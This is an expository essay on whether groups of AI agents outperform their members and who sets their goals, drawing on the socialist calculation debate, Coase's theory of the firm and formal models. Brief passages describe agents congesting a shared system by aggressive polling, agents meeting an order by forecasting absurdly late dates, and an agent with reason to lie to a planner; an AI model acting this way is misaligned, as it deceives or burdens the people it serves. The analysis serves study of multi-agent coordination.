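# Whether groups of AI agents can exceed their members, and who steers them

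## What it means for a group of AI agents to exceed its members

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to work on a task somebody has set it. The model is usually a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. The tools let it search the web, run code or send messages, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. A collective is a set of agents whose actions depend on one another, no matter who arranged it. Some collectives run inside commercial products, and researchers have set up others, with dozens of agents, to look for software flaws, write programs or sell goods in simulated markets.

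A group of AI agents may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and some researchers expect general intelligence to appear first in a group of less capable systems. A group may also produce results that nobody asked for. Both claims need definitions before they can be tested, because "better than its members" can mean at least four things, and a group can work towards something that none of its members was instructed to pursue.

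### How agents work together

In one common arrangement, a single agent, called an orchestrator, splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built its research assistant this way. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the search and starts three to five helpers at once. Each helper has its own context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at one time, and sends back condensed findings. Each helper needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and a clear boundary to its task. Early versions of the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

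Agents can also work as equals on a shared forum. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents received the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they reviewed one another's findings on the forum. Nobody divided up the work, but the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A separate agent ruled on whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

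*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates orchestration with a financial report. Agent A sends B to find the company's filings, C to extract the figures and D to analyse the trend, then writes the summary. The paper adds that agents might instead buy the skills they lack from each other in a market. An agent that needed a trend analysis would pay another to run it, that one might pay a third for the figures, and no agent would have to know the whole plan.

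### Four standards of comparison

Research on human teams supplies two of the standards. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of that research, defines weak synergy as a team doing better than its average member, and strong synergy as a team doing better than its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) tested human groups against both. Two stricter comparisons are easy to run with AI agents. A developer can count the tokens (units of text a model reads or writes) each agent uses and let a single agent use as many as the whole group. A developer can also give one agent all the information the members hold between them.

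An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A wholesaler wants to know what day each of 100 shipments will arrive. One agent has the port's records, another has the carrier's, and a third has the weather reports. Working alone, each using 5,000 tokens per shipment, they get 50, 40 and 30 right. Then they discuss each shipment, using a total of 30,000 tokens per shipment, and get 56 right.

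| Standard | Comparison | Correct out of 100 | Does the collective's 56 beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | Mean of the three agents alone | 40 | Yes |
| Best member | Port agent alone, 5,000 tokens per shipment | 50 | Yes |
| Best member, same computation | Port agent alone, 30,000 tokens per shipment | 60 | No |
| One agent with all the information | One agent with all three sets of records, 30,000 tokens per shipment | 80 | No |

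A wholesaler who stopped at the second row would credit the discussion with a gain that the port agent could have made by thinking longer. The last row shows that the three sets of records together were enough for 80 correct forecasts, but the agents failed to use much of that information in their discussion.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language models consistently beat their average member but had more trouble matching their best. Its headline figure, a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% on five benchmarks, compares the team with an ideal score that picks the right agent for each problem, rather than with the best single model over the whole test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, the team scored 28%, the best single model 29% and the ideal 47.5%. On a mathematics test, the team scored 63% and the best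 single model 73.5%. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each problem, it beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but no team in ordinary use would have that information.

Results are more favourable for creative work. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), the best team set-up beat a single agent for all three models tested both alone and in teams. With GPT-4.1, the mean creativity score rose from 0.253 to 0.298. But three or six agents in discussion normally write far more text than one, so this is evidence on the second standard and does not settle the third.

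The third standard, the equal-budget comparison, matters because collectives use many more tokens than single agents. Anthropic's orchestrated system did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own research test. But Anthropic also found that token use by itself explained 80% of the variance in scores on a test of finding obscure facts online, and that its collectives used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held reasoning tokens equal on questions that require linking several facts. A single agent matched or beat five collective designs at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

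In the search for software flaws, the group's advantage over separate agents depends on which flaws are counted. The 45 agents on the forum found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million, so the forum found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the forum's flaws were outside the directories to which the separate agents were restricted, and inside those directories Anthropic judged the tokens used per flaw to be comparable. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both was more useful than either comparison suggests.

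Tests of the fourth standard use "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists devised for human groups. The facts that all members share point to a wrong answer, and each member also holds a private fact that helps to reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) includes an evacuation with three possible destinations. Everyone knows that two towns have shelter ready and that a mudslide blocks the trails to a hill. The four agents must pool their private facts to learn that the river is about to flood the bridge to one town and that fire has stopped a truck on the way to the other town's tunnel. The hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, and single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time.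 Newer models can do much better. In Anthropic's version, groups built on its Claude Mythos 5 model scored about 85%, while the other models' groups scored between 17% and 36%. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well as the collective. Tran and Kiela let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that members of a collective pass on, which are a function of C. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), which means the messages cannot carry more information about the answer than the context does. An agent holding C could also write the same messages itself and apply the same decision rule to them, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than the collective's.

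The proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of C. Real models lose track of long or noisy material, and no inequality establishes whether a damaged reading of C is better than M. In experiments, a chain of agents did better than a single agent when 70% of the context was masked or replaced with random tokens, but the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added. The proof also treats C as fixed, but agents that search the web gain new information. Sometimes nobody can assemble C, because its owners are rivals or the law keeps the parts separate. A group can therefore be useful even when a single agent with all the information would do better. Overall, the evidence is mixed and results depend heavily on the task, as *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) also concludes.

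### Markets, hierarchies and planners

A market coordinates agents through prices and voluntary exchange. A hierarchy coordinates them through authority, with some agents assigning and checking the work of others. A planner is a single decision-maker that gathers the information and allocates all the work or resources.

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, compared a market and a hierarchy inside one parts distribution company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped those items needed about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. A purchaser asked three or four manufacturers for a price and relied on competition for most of the evaluation. A warehouse foreman had to watch people work, compare what he saw with written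 rules, and redirect them.

In Ouchi's account, a market needs prices and a way to enforce honest dealing. Enforcement costs little where everyone punishes a cheat who is caught, but it is prohibitively expensive where each party has to protect itself through surveillance and exhaustive contracts. A hierarchy needs rules, which hold less information than prices because a manager must still observe the work, put a value on it and compare that value with the rule. Managers must also enforce their authority, which subordinates have to accept as legitimate. Ouchi's warehouse could not just switch to prices because many of its tasks were unique or done in teams, and a manager who tried to price them would end up rebuilding the hierarchy to measure them.

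A planner has to know the most: what every member has learned, what each can do, and how to rank the possible results. It must also ensure that members report truthfully and do the work it assigns. People have long disputed whether any planner could gather knowledge that is spread across many members and held in full by none. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites Hayek (1945) for the view that markets coordinate such knowledge. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that AI may make central planning more feasible. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee.

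Real collectives mix these forms. Ouchi's purchasers used a market, but their director supervised them by giving orders. Anthropic's lead agent allocates all the work, as a planner would, but it receives only summaries from its helpers, so the system is closer to a two-level hierarchy.

### Whose goal the collective pursues

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares a designer's instructions to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. An agent may therefore work effectively towards something its principal did not want.

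A group's aggregate goal is the outcome its behaviour promotes, which may differ from every member's instructions. *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) quotes the management theorist Chester Barnard on a man who enlists others to move a stone: "the objective ceases to be personal". A group of AI agents can produce a result that no member sought. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. Lacking any other way to coordinate, they set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. The agents' combined requests congested the system, and one run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

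Specifying a goal and overseeing its pursuit are separate jobs. Suppose the wholesaler orders that no shipment may arrive later than forecast. The agents can comply by forecasting very late dates, and closer supervision will not help, because every forecast obeys the order. If the wholesaler instead asks for accurate dates but never checks them against arrivals, the order is sound, but nobody would notice if the agents ignored it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that whole markets of agents could serve social goals, provided that people first decide what those goals are. On oversight, Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to one result, and that central supervision may be impossible.

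### How agents differ from people as members

Economists developed their theories of organisation for people, and agents differ from people in ways that change what the theories predict. A developer can copy an agent with its memory, so a collective can add a fully briefed member immediately and halt it when the work is done. Genewein and colleagues count this among the main advantages of digital intelligence.

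Copies also share habits and errors. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When another group was asked to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those on similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Agreement among ten copies may therefore add little to the opinion of one. Agents with different histories and underlying models should vary more. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a collective of near-identical agents can gain anything beyond parallel work.

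Agents can pass on whole books' worth of context in seconds, where a human colleague would have to summarise. But reading and writing use tokens, and Anthropic estimates that transmitting context takes about as many as acting on it. Long planning meetings are worthwhile when talking takes much less effort than working, so they may not be worthwhile for agents. The hidden-profile results also show that agents able to share a fact often fail to share it or act on it.

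Finally, agents have little reputation to lose. Ouchi's market needs little surveillance because a trader who cheats will meet the same people again. An agent that its owner can delete, copy or rename doesn't face that prospect unless someone builds a lasting record of its conduct. Without such a record, a market of agents needs the surveillance that reputation would otherwise replace.

For any collective, we can therefore ask whether it did more than its members could, and by which of the four standards. We can also ask who or what decided its goal, which could come from a principal's order, an orchestrator's division of the work, the rules of a market, or the combined effect of behaviour that nobody planned.

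## Central planning and whether one planner can know what its agents know

An agent that has all of a group's information should do at least as well as the group, provided it can use that information well. This favours a central planner wherever someone can collect the information. Economists have argued for a century over whether anyone can, in the socialist calculation debate, which concerned planning boards that would run a whole national economy. An orchestrator of AI agents faces a smaller version of the same task, because it has to assign work based on what its agents report. Some economists also think that AI could now do much of what the boards could not.

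### Prices, planning boards and scattered facts

The Austrian economist Mises (1920) opened the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* by asking how a state that owned every factory and mine would choose between ways of making things. Its citizens could still trade the consumer goods they received, perhaps one cigar for five cigarettes. But the state would own all the capital goods, meaning the machines, materials and half-finished products used to make other goods, so nobody could trade them and they would have no prices.

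Mises accepted that a society can choose its ends without prices. People can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and can decide whether they would rather have 500 hectolitres of oil. The difficulty is choosing the means. A government might use a river to generate electricity, extend a coal mine, or find better uses for the coal it has. Each project takes different materials and kinds of labour over many years, and without a common unit nobody can compare their costs. Mises thought a household can manage without prices because one person can see the whole of it. An orchestrator with five helpers may be closer to his household than to his socialist state.

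Suppose a builder can put up a warehouse with either three tonnes of steel and ten hours of crane time, or two tonnes and 20 hours. Steel costs $100 a tonne. If crane time costs $20 an hour, the first method costs $500 and the second $600. At $5 an hour, the first costs $350 and the second $300. The better choice depends on how much other builders need the crane, which the price reflects. A planning board that sees only tonnes and hours cannot tell which method is better.

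Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in 1936 that a planner could have prices without a market in capital goods. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), a history written from Mises's side, describes his scheme. Consumer goods and labour are still traded in markets, but the state owns the firms. Managers must charge what it costs to make one more unit and produce at the scale where average cost is lowest. A central board sets the price of each input, raising it when stocks run down and lowering it when they pile up.

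In the warehouse example, the board could start by pricing crane time at $5 an hour. Builders would choose the second method, cranes would run short, and the board would raise the price. Above $10, the first method is cheaper, so builders would switch to it without the board having to learn how anyone builds a warehouse. In 1908, the Italian economist Enrico Barone had described a planned economy as a system of equations and concluded that nobody could solve them in practice. Lange's board would find the right prices without solving them, by trial and error, as Lange thought markets did. For decades, many economists believed that Lange had won the debate.

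Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that economists had misunderstood the problem of how to use resources. Finding the best use would be a matter of pure logic if one mind held all the relevant facts, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows which machine is idle. To compile statistics, a planning board has to combine items that differ in location and quality, and so loses differences that may matter to a decision. Conditions also change daily, and goods keep flowing only because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver.

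Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide. They also need some information about the rest of the economy, which they can get from prices. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and other users economise without needing to know which of the two happened. Auctions can carry information between AI agents in a similar way. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same allocation, but he thought no mind would ever have all of that information.

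Lange's board also uses prices and leaves managers free to act on what they know locally, so Hayek needed a further argument against it. According to Boettke and colleagues, he objected that Lange's two rules describe the outcome of competition. To produce at the lowest cost, a manager has to know the cheapest method, which firms discover by trying to undercut each other. The rules are of little help to a manager without rivals, especially when tastes and technology keep changing.

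Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967, after his death. He now proposed solving the equations on a computer and getting the answer in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", a line quoted by Boettke and colleagues. But he granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to fall back on the market.

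### Computation, knowledge and incentives

Lange's computer solves only one of a planner's problems, which is computation. Even with perfect data, calculating the best plan for a large economy is an enormous task. According to the foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises, Soviet planners had to set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that, with the help of computers, a complete and balanced plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years. More computing power reduces this problem, and enough would remove it.

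The second obstacle is knowledge. A computer works only with the data it receives, so if a crane operator notices a worn cable and tells nobody, even a faster computer will produce the wrong schedule. Language models can help in a way that faster arithmetic can't, because they can use the kind of knowledge that Hayek said people could not send to a central authority "in statistical form". A model can read the operator's notes, the maintenance log and the messages between sites. But somebody still has to write the notes, and the facts must not change before the plan arrives.

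Incentives would remain a problem even if the planner could compute anything and every member could describe everything it knew, because members may lie or ignore the plan. The introduction to the same edition of Mises reports that Hayek asked what would motivate Lange's managers and who would stop them from cheating. He expected the state to need an army of controllers to check their calculations. Soviet planners rewarded waste by setting each enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10%, a factory that spent $200 on a job earned twice as much as one that did it for $100.

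Some market socialists refused to discuss incentives. Boettke and colleagues found "No truck with incentive talk" on the first page of lecture notes by E. F. Durbin, a British economist who taught socialist planning. Hayek usually assumed in this debate that everyone meant well. His argument about knowledge therefore applies even if every manager is honest, and a planner who answered it would still have to deal with dishonest managers.

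What a planner does depends on its motives as well as its information. The economist Daron Acemoglu pointed out in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from Ukraine in the early 1930s, so the resulting famine, which killed five million Ukrainians, did not come from a failure of calculation. Better data and a faster computer make a planner more effective at pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. How well a group performs is therefore a separate question from who sets its goal, and the calculation debate was mostly about performance.

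### Two managers and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) built a model with all three obstacles to ask when AI makes central control more efficient. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in the same chain. Each café is an asset, and either the headquarters owns both or each manager owns one.

The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then puts effort into something no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they earn money and divide it by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Ownership affects the division because a party that owns a café can earn something from it even if the others leave. A party will put in more effort if it expects to keep more of what that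 effort produces.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a party's effort is worth when the headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, joint direction adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value a manager can obtain without the headquarters. It ranges from 0, for a manager who can do nothing alone, to 1.

Let v be the value that one more unit of a manager's effort adds when the manager works with the headquarters and only one café. Let g be the value it adds when all three parties cooperate. Under the Shapley value, the return to the manager from that extra effort is:

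- if the headquarters owns both cafés: g/3 + λv/6
- if the manager owns the café: g/3 + v/6 + αv/2

The first is larger when λ/6 exceeds 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Ownership always strengthens the headquarters' incentive to invest, so when the inequality holds, all three parties have more reason to put in effort under central ownership, and the chain earns more. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's Proposition 1. If a manager alone can obtain a fifth of the value, α is 0.2, and the chain earns more under central ownership whenever coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also earn more below 1.6 if the headquarters' effort matters enough.

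Proposition 2 adds Hayek's problem, making each café useless without local knowledge that its manager cannot hand over. Even if the headquarters owns both cafés, when it deals with one manager it can run only that manager's café, because the other manager holds the knowledge needed for the other one. The manager's return therefore no longer includes the coordination multiplier. Headquarters ownership now weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening the headquarters' own, so the chain earns more if the managers own the cafés.

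The figures below use α = 0.2 and v = $60, and leave out g/3, which appears on both sides.

| Local knowledge | λ | Manager's return if headquarters owns both cafés | Manager's return if the manager owns one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable | 2 | $20 | $16 |
| Transferable | 1.5 | $15 | $16 |
| Not transferable | 2 | $10 | $16 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves businesses from the last row to the first because it turns what local people know into data that a company can copy and send. Systems can learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts or eye-tracking, even if the worker could never explain them. Hayek's shopkeeper knew better than any distant executive what surplus stock was available, but Walmart's headquarters can now work out much of that from detailed sales data. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the café, Proposition 1 applies again.

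Computation enters when there are more cafés than the headquarters can keep track of. With N managers who are all alike, and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés at a time, central ownership is sure to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the multiplier has to exceed about 12 if the headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. More computing power or a model that can read a thousand pages at once raises K. The formula assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same λ whether the headquarters links two cafés or 100. In a real chain, linking the last few cafés might add very little.

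### How far the model reaches

Some real businesses fit the model. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This figure is weaker evidence, because large chains can grow for many reasons and most of the period came before language models.

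None of this tells us much about planning a whole economy. Mises wrote in 1920 that state-owned firms could keep meaningful accounts only because they operated in a society that still had markets. The same is true of Walmart, which buys from suppliers and competes for customers at prices it does not control alone. Its success is evidence that central control can work inside a firm. The economist Ronald Coase expected some planning there because using a market is costly.

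The model also needs care when applied to AI agents. A café manager works harder as an owner because the manager keeps more of the money. An agent that belongs to its principal keeps nothing, and its effort depends on its training and instructions. If every agent in a collective has the same owner, the model's main argument for decentralisation largely stops applying. It applies again when the agents act for different principals, each of whom can gain from knowing more than the others.

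Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions under which decentralisation would survive even very capable AI. Some information may be hard to codify, such as what a person reads in a customer's face or how to handle a case so rare that there is almost no data on it. Distance matters when decisions are urgent. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must act alone, and trading programs need to be near the exchange because milliseconds count. Contracts between machines will also leave things out, so an agent may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Privacy and competition law can prevent a company from pooling data, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence.

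They add that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local managers. If headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy, every manager can have it, and decentralisation may become possible where it was not before. This seems especially relevant to AI agents, since a developer can give every agent the same briefing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation overall, because they think the exceptions will shrink as AI improves and local managers with full information may still fail to coordinate. Their prediction depends on a high λ and a low α, neither of which they measure for any real business.

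### Knowledge that only trading creates

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, local knowledge already exists, and the only question is who can own it. Boettke and colleagues, writing a year earlier in response to previous enthusiasts for planning by computer, argue that most economic knowledge doesn't exist until people produce it by buying, selling and competing, so a planner who sets prices without a market can't have it. A supplier, for example, may not know how cheaply it can make a part until a rival offers to make it for less. If the planner abolishes that competition, nobody learns the lower figure and AI has nothing to codify.

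This is the most serious of the replies, because better data collection would not answer it. It is unclear how much economic knowledge it covers. A planner could run trials, such as changing a price in a few shops and watching what customers do, or set agents to compete for the same job. But the more the planner relies on competition, the more the system resembles a market with a single owner.

Forecasting raises a similar dispute. Samothrakis, an advocate of planning, argued in 2021 that most people want much the same basic things and that their habits change slowly, so machine learning could predict demand. Boettke and colleagues answer that everyone wants shelter but some would give up floor space for a garden, and that a planner could not have predicted demand for smartphones from records of landline use. A system with detailed data on each household could probably handle the first problem.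 The second is harder because there are no data on a product that nobody has thought of yet.

Boettke and colleagues connect this to entrepreneurship. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, they compare noticing a business opportunity to swimming or cycling, which people can do well without being able to explain how. They infer that a computer cannot use such knowledge, because nobody can put it into words. That inference is now doubtful, because machine learning can copy a skill from examples, such as the transcripts and eye-tracking data that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, without needing an explanation.

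Boettke and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that competing firms can use AI too. A planning board with a powerful computer may know more than any one firm, but thousands of firms with similar computers would still have more chances to spot a problem. How far this applies to AI agents depends on how different they are from one another. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions may notice far fewer than a thousand different opportunities, whether they work for a planner or trade in a market.

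In *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes computation from what Mises called calculation, which requires somebody to judge what they would give up by using a resource one way rather than another. That judgment depends on what they want. Kiesling quotes the researcher Stephen Phelan, who wrote that in every AI task so far a human had specified which outcomes mattered. The argument implies that a planner's goal has to come from outside the computation, but it allows for a planner that asks people what they want or infers it from what they buy. Mises saw that prices have a related limit, since the accounts of a waterworks leave out the beauty of the waterfall it spoils, except where the loss keeps tourists away.

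More computing power does not remove an agent's incentive to lie. Suppose a wholesaler's planner asks a carrier's agent whether a ship will be late. The agent knows that it will be, and that saying so will lose the carrier the contract. A larger computer may help the planner check the answer against port records, but the agent still has the same reason to lie. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that make honesty in each participant's interest, starts from this problem.

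### Four agents with different facts

The calculation debate produced few experiments, but with AI agents it is easy to compare a group whose facts are scattered among its members with a single agent that has them all. Anthropic did this in its hidden-profile experiment of August 2026. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, two investments or two properties, and then voted. The shared facts favoured the worse option, while the private facts favoured the better one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted a success when the better option won a majority.

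Groups of most models succeeded only 17% to 36% of the time, compared with about 85% for Claude Mythos 5 groups and nearly 100% for a single agent with all the facts. There were only two options, so a group that tossed one coin would be right half the time. If four agents each voted at random, at least three would pick the better option in 31% of episodes. The weakest groups scored below 31%, so their shared facts were misleading them and discussion did not correct this.

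Anthropic compares the failure to what psychologists have found in human groups. Discussion settles on what everybody already knows, and members either never mention their private facts or stop pressing them once the others seem to agree. An orchestrator with well-informed agents may therefore receive four summaries of the same shared facts unless it asks for the private ones. The Mythos 5 result suggests that better models lose much less this way, though Mythos 5 groups still fell about 15 points short of the single agent.

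The experiment favours central decision-making over discussion when someone can put all the facts in front of one agent. Hayek would have accepted that, since he thought that once one mind had all the facts, only a problem of logic remained. But he doubted that one mind could gather them all, and in this experiment the researchers supplied them. The single agent did not have to find out who knew what or persuade anyone to tell it. A closer test of a planner would divide the facts among four agents and make a fifth collect them before deciding.

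Every fact in the experiment was also something the researchers could write down. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, all the local knowledge was transferable, so the experiment covers only cases where their first proposition might apply, and none covered by their second. It didn't test knowledge that comes from practice or appears only when people trade. The groups had no prices either. Hayek's tin users coordinate through prices without pooling what they know about tin, so a group that is bad at discussion might still do well in a market.

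The experiment also had a right answer fixed in advance. Outside an experiment, a group could pool every fact about two houses and still need somebody to decide whether a garden matters more than a short commute.

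## The firm and how large an organisation of AI agents can grow

The calculation debate was about whole economies, but every market economy contains much planning, because managers direct the work inside firms. Economists have a theory of how much work a firm should manage itself and how much it should buy from other firms. Anyone who uses AI agents faces the same choice. For example, a wholesaler that needs weather forecasts can run its own forecasting agents or buy forecasts from another company.

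### Why firms exist

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that the inside of a firm does not fit the way economists of the 1930s usually described an economy, with prices deciding where every resource goes. A worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, not because wages have risen there. If prices coordinate people so well, it is unclear why anybody needs managers.

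Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now speak of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions, within limits, for a wage.

This kind of contract is most useful when the buyer does not yet know what it will want. A year in advance, a wholesaler can order 500 pallets but cannot list every question it will need a researcher to answer. Coase expected firms to matter more for services than for goods, because buyers can specify the main features of goods beforehand.

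Coase also considered other explanations for why firms exist. Some people might accept lower pay to work under somebody else, but most seem to prefer being their own boss. The economist Frank Knight had argued that firms exist because of uncertainty, with confident people guaranteeing cautious people's wages in return for directing their work. Coase replied that people with good judgment can sell advice, and that contractors receive a guaranteed sum without anyone directing their work.

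### What limits a firm's size

Coase had to explain why markets still exist if firms save on contracts: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He thought that as a firm grows, organising one more transaction becomes more expensive and managers make more mistakes about where to use resources. Both problems get worse when the firm's activities are far apart, differ from one another, or face changing prices. Some people may also want higher pay to work for a large firm. A firm will therefore expand until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

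Suppose our wholesaler needs ten services, such as forecasts, customs forms and route plans, and each costs the same to produce in-house or outside. Buying a service adds $4 for finding and checking a supplier. Organising the first service in-house adds $1, the second $2, the third $3 and so on, because the manager has more to keep track of. A firm brings an activity in-house when organising it adds less cost than buying it, so the wholesaler will bring in three services, could go either way on the fourth, and will buy the other six.

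Economists made little use of Coase's article until Oliver Williamson built transaction cost economics on it, according to AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*. In 1967, Williamson traced the rising cost of organising to loss of control. A manager can supervise only a few people, so a larger firm needs more layers, and each layer passes on orders and reports imperfectly. Suppose each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended. If every manager directs five people, a workforce of 15,625 is six layers below the top, and only 53% of the original intention reaches it. If every manager could direct 125, two layers would be enough and 81% would get through. An orchestrator that could supervise 125 agents would therefore reduce the loss of control, even if its orders were no clearer than a person's.

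Williamson also studied what happens when a contract leaves something out. Suppose a supplier trains a forecasting agent on one wholesaler's records. The agent is of little use to anyone else, so once the supplier has paid for the training, the wholesaler can press for a lower price. The supplier can also refuse to handle a case the contract does not mention. If both foresee such disputes, the supplier may never train the agent. A wholesaler that owns the agent can settle an unforeseen case by giving an order.

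Why can't a large firm leave its divisions alone, step in only where that helps, and so always do at least as well as a group of small firms? Part of Williamson's answer was that employees, like the café managers, try less hard when they don't own the business, but this may not be true of AI agents.

### A model with people and AI agents

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model in which people and AI agents join competing firms. They separate competence, which is how well the members do the tasks themselves, from coordination ability, which is how well they work with others. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

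L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c × 1/(1 + m)

where L is the team's competence and c is its members' average coordination ability.

The exponential term represents the gain from dividing up the work. It is 2.4 for one worker, 4.5 for six, and always below 5.8, so most of the gain comes early. The term (1 + m)^c represents what workers gain by building on each other's results, and 1/(1 + m) represents the attention they lose to dealing with more colleagues. The product of these last two terms is (1 + m)^(c − 1), which falls as the firm grows whenever c is below 1.

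Output per worker peaks where the gain from dividing the work more finely no longer outweighs this loss. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − c)/(1 + m), and therefore

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

With a coordination ability of 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six.

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. All twelve have a coordination ability of 0.75. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, 2/(1/coding + 1/writing), which is low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

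| Arrangement | Competence | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six coders, each working alone | 1.8 | 3.6 | 21.8 |
| Six coders in one firm | 1.8 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Twelve coders in one firm | 1.8 | 4.8 | 57.2 |
| Twelve coders in two firms | 1.8 | 5.0 | 59.5 |
| Six coders and six writers in one firm | 5 | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| Six coders and six writers in two mixed firms | 5 | 13.8 | 165.3 |

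The mixed team easily beats its best member, but the formula guarantees this for people with opposite strengths. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than any coder or writer alone, but a firm of its copies would still lose to a mixed human team that coordinated equally well. In this model, copies of one AI gain only from dividing the work and building on each other's results, because averaging identical scores doesn't raise their competence.

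Imas and colleagues then add two coordinators, who score just 1 at both tasks but have a coordination ability of 0.97. Alone, each would produce about 2.3 units, less than anyone else, so a test of individual skill would rank them last. Adding one to each mixed team raises the best team size to seven and the teams' combined output from 165.3 to 182.0, so each coordinator contributes more than eight units.

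Competence (L) has no effect on the best size because it multiplies output by the same factor at every size. If L doubles, a firm of six and a firm of 60 both produce twice as much, and the firm of six is still more productive per worker. Coordination ability does change the best size because it affects how fast output per worker falls as the firm grows. The table shows this for a competence of 5.

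| Coordination ability | Best size | Output per member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |

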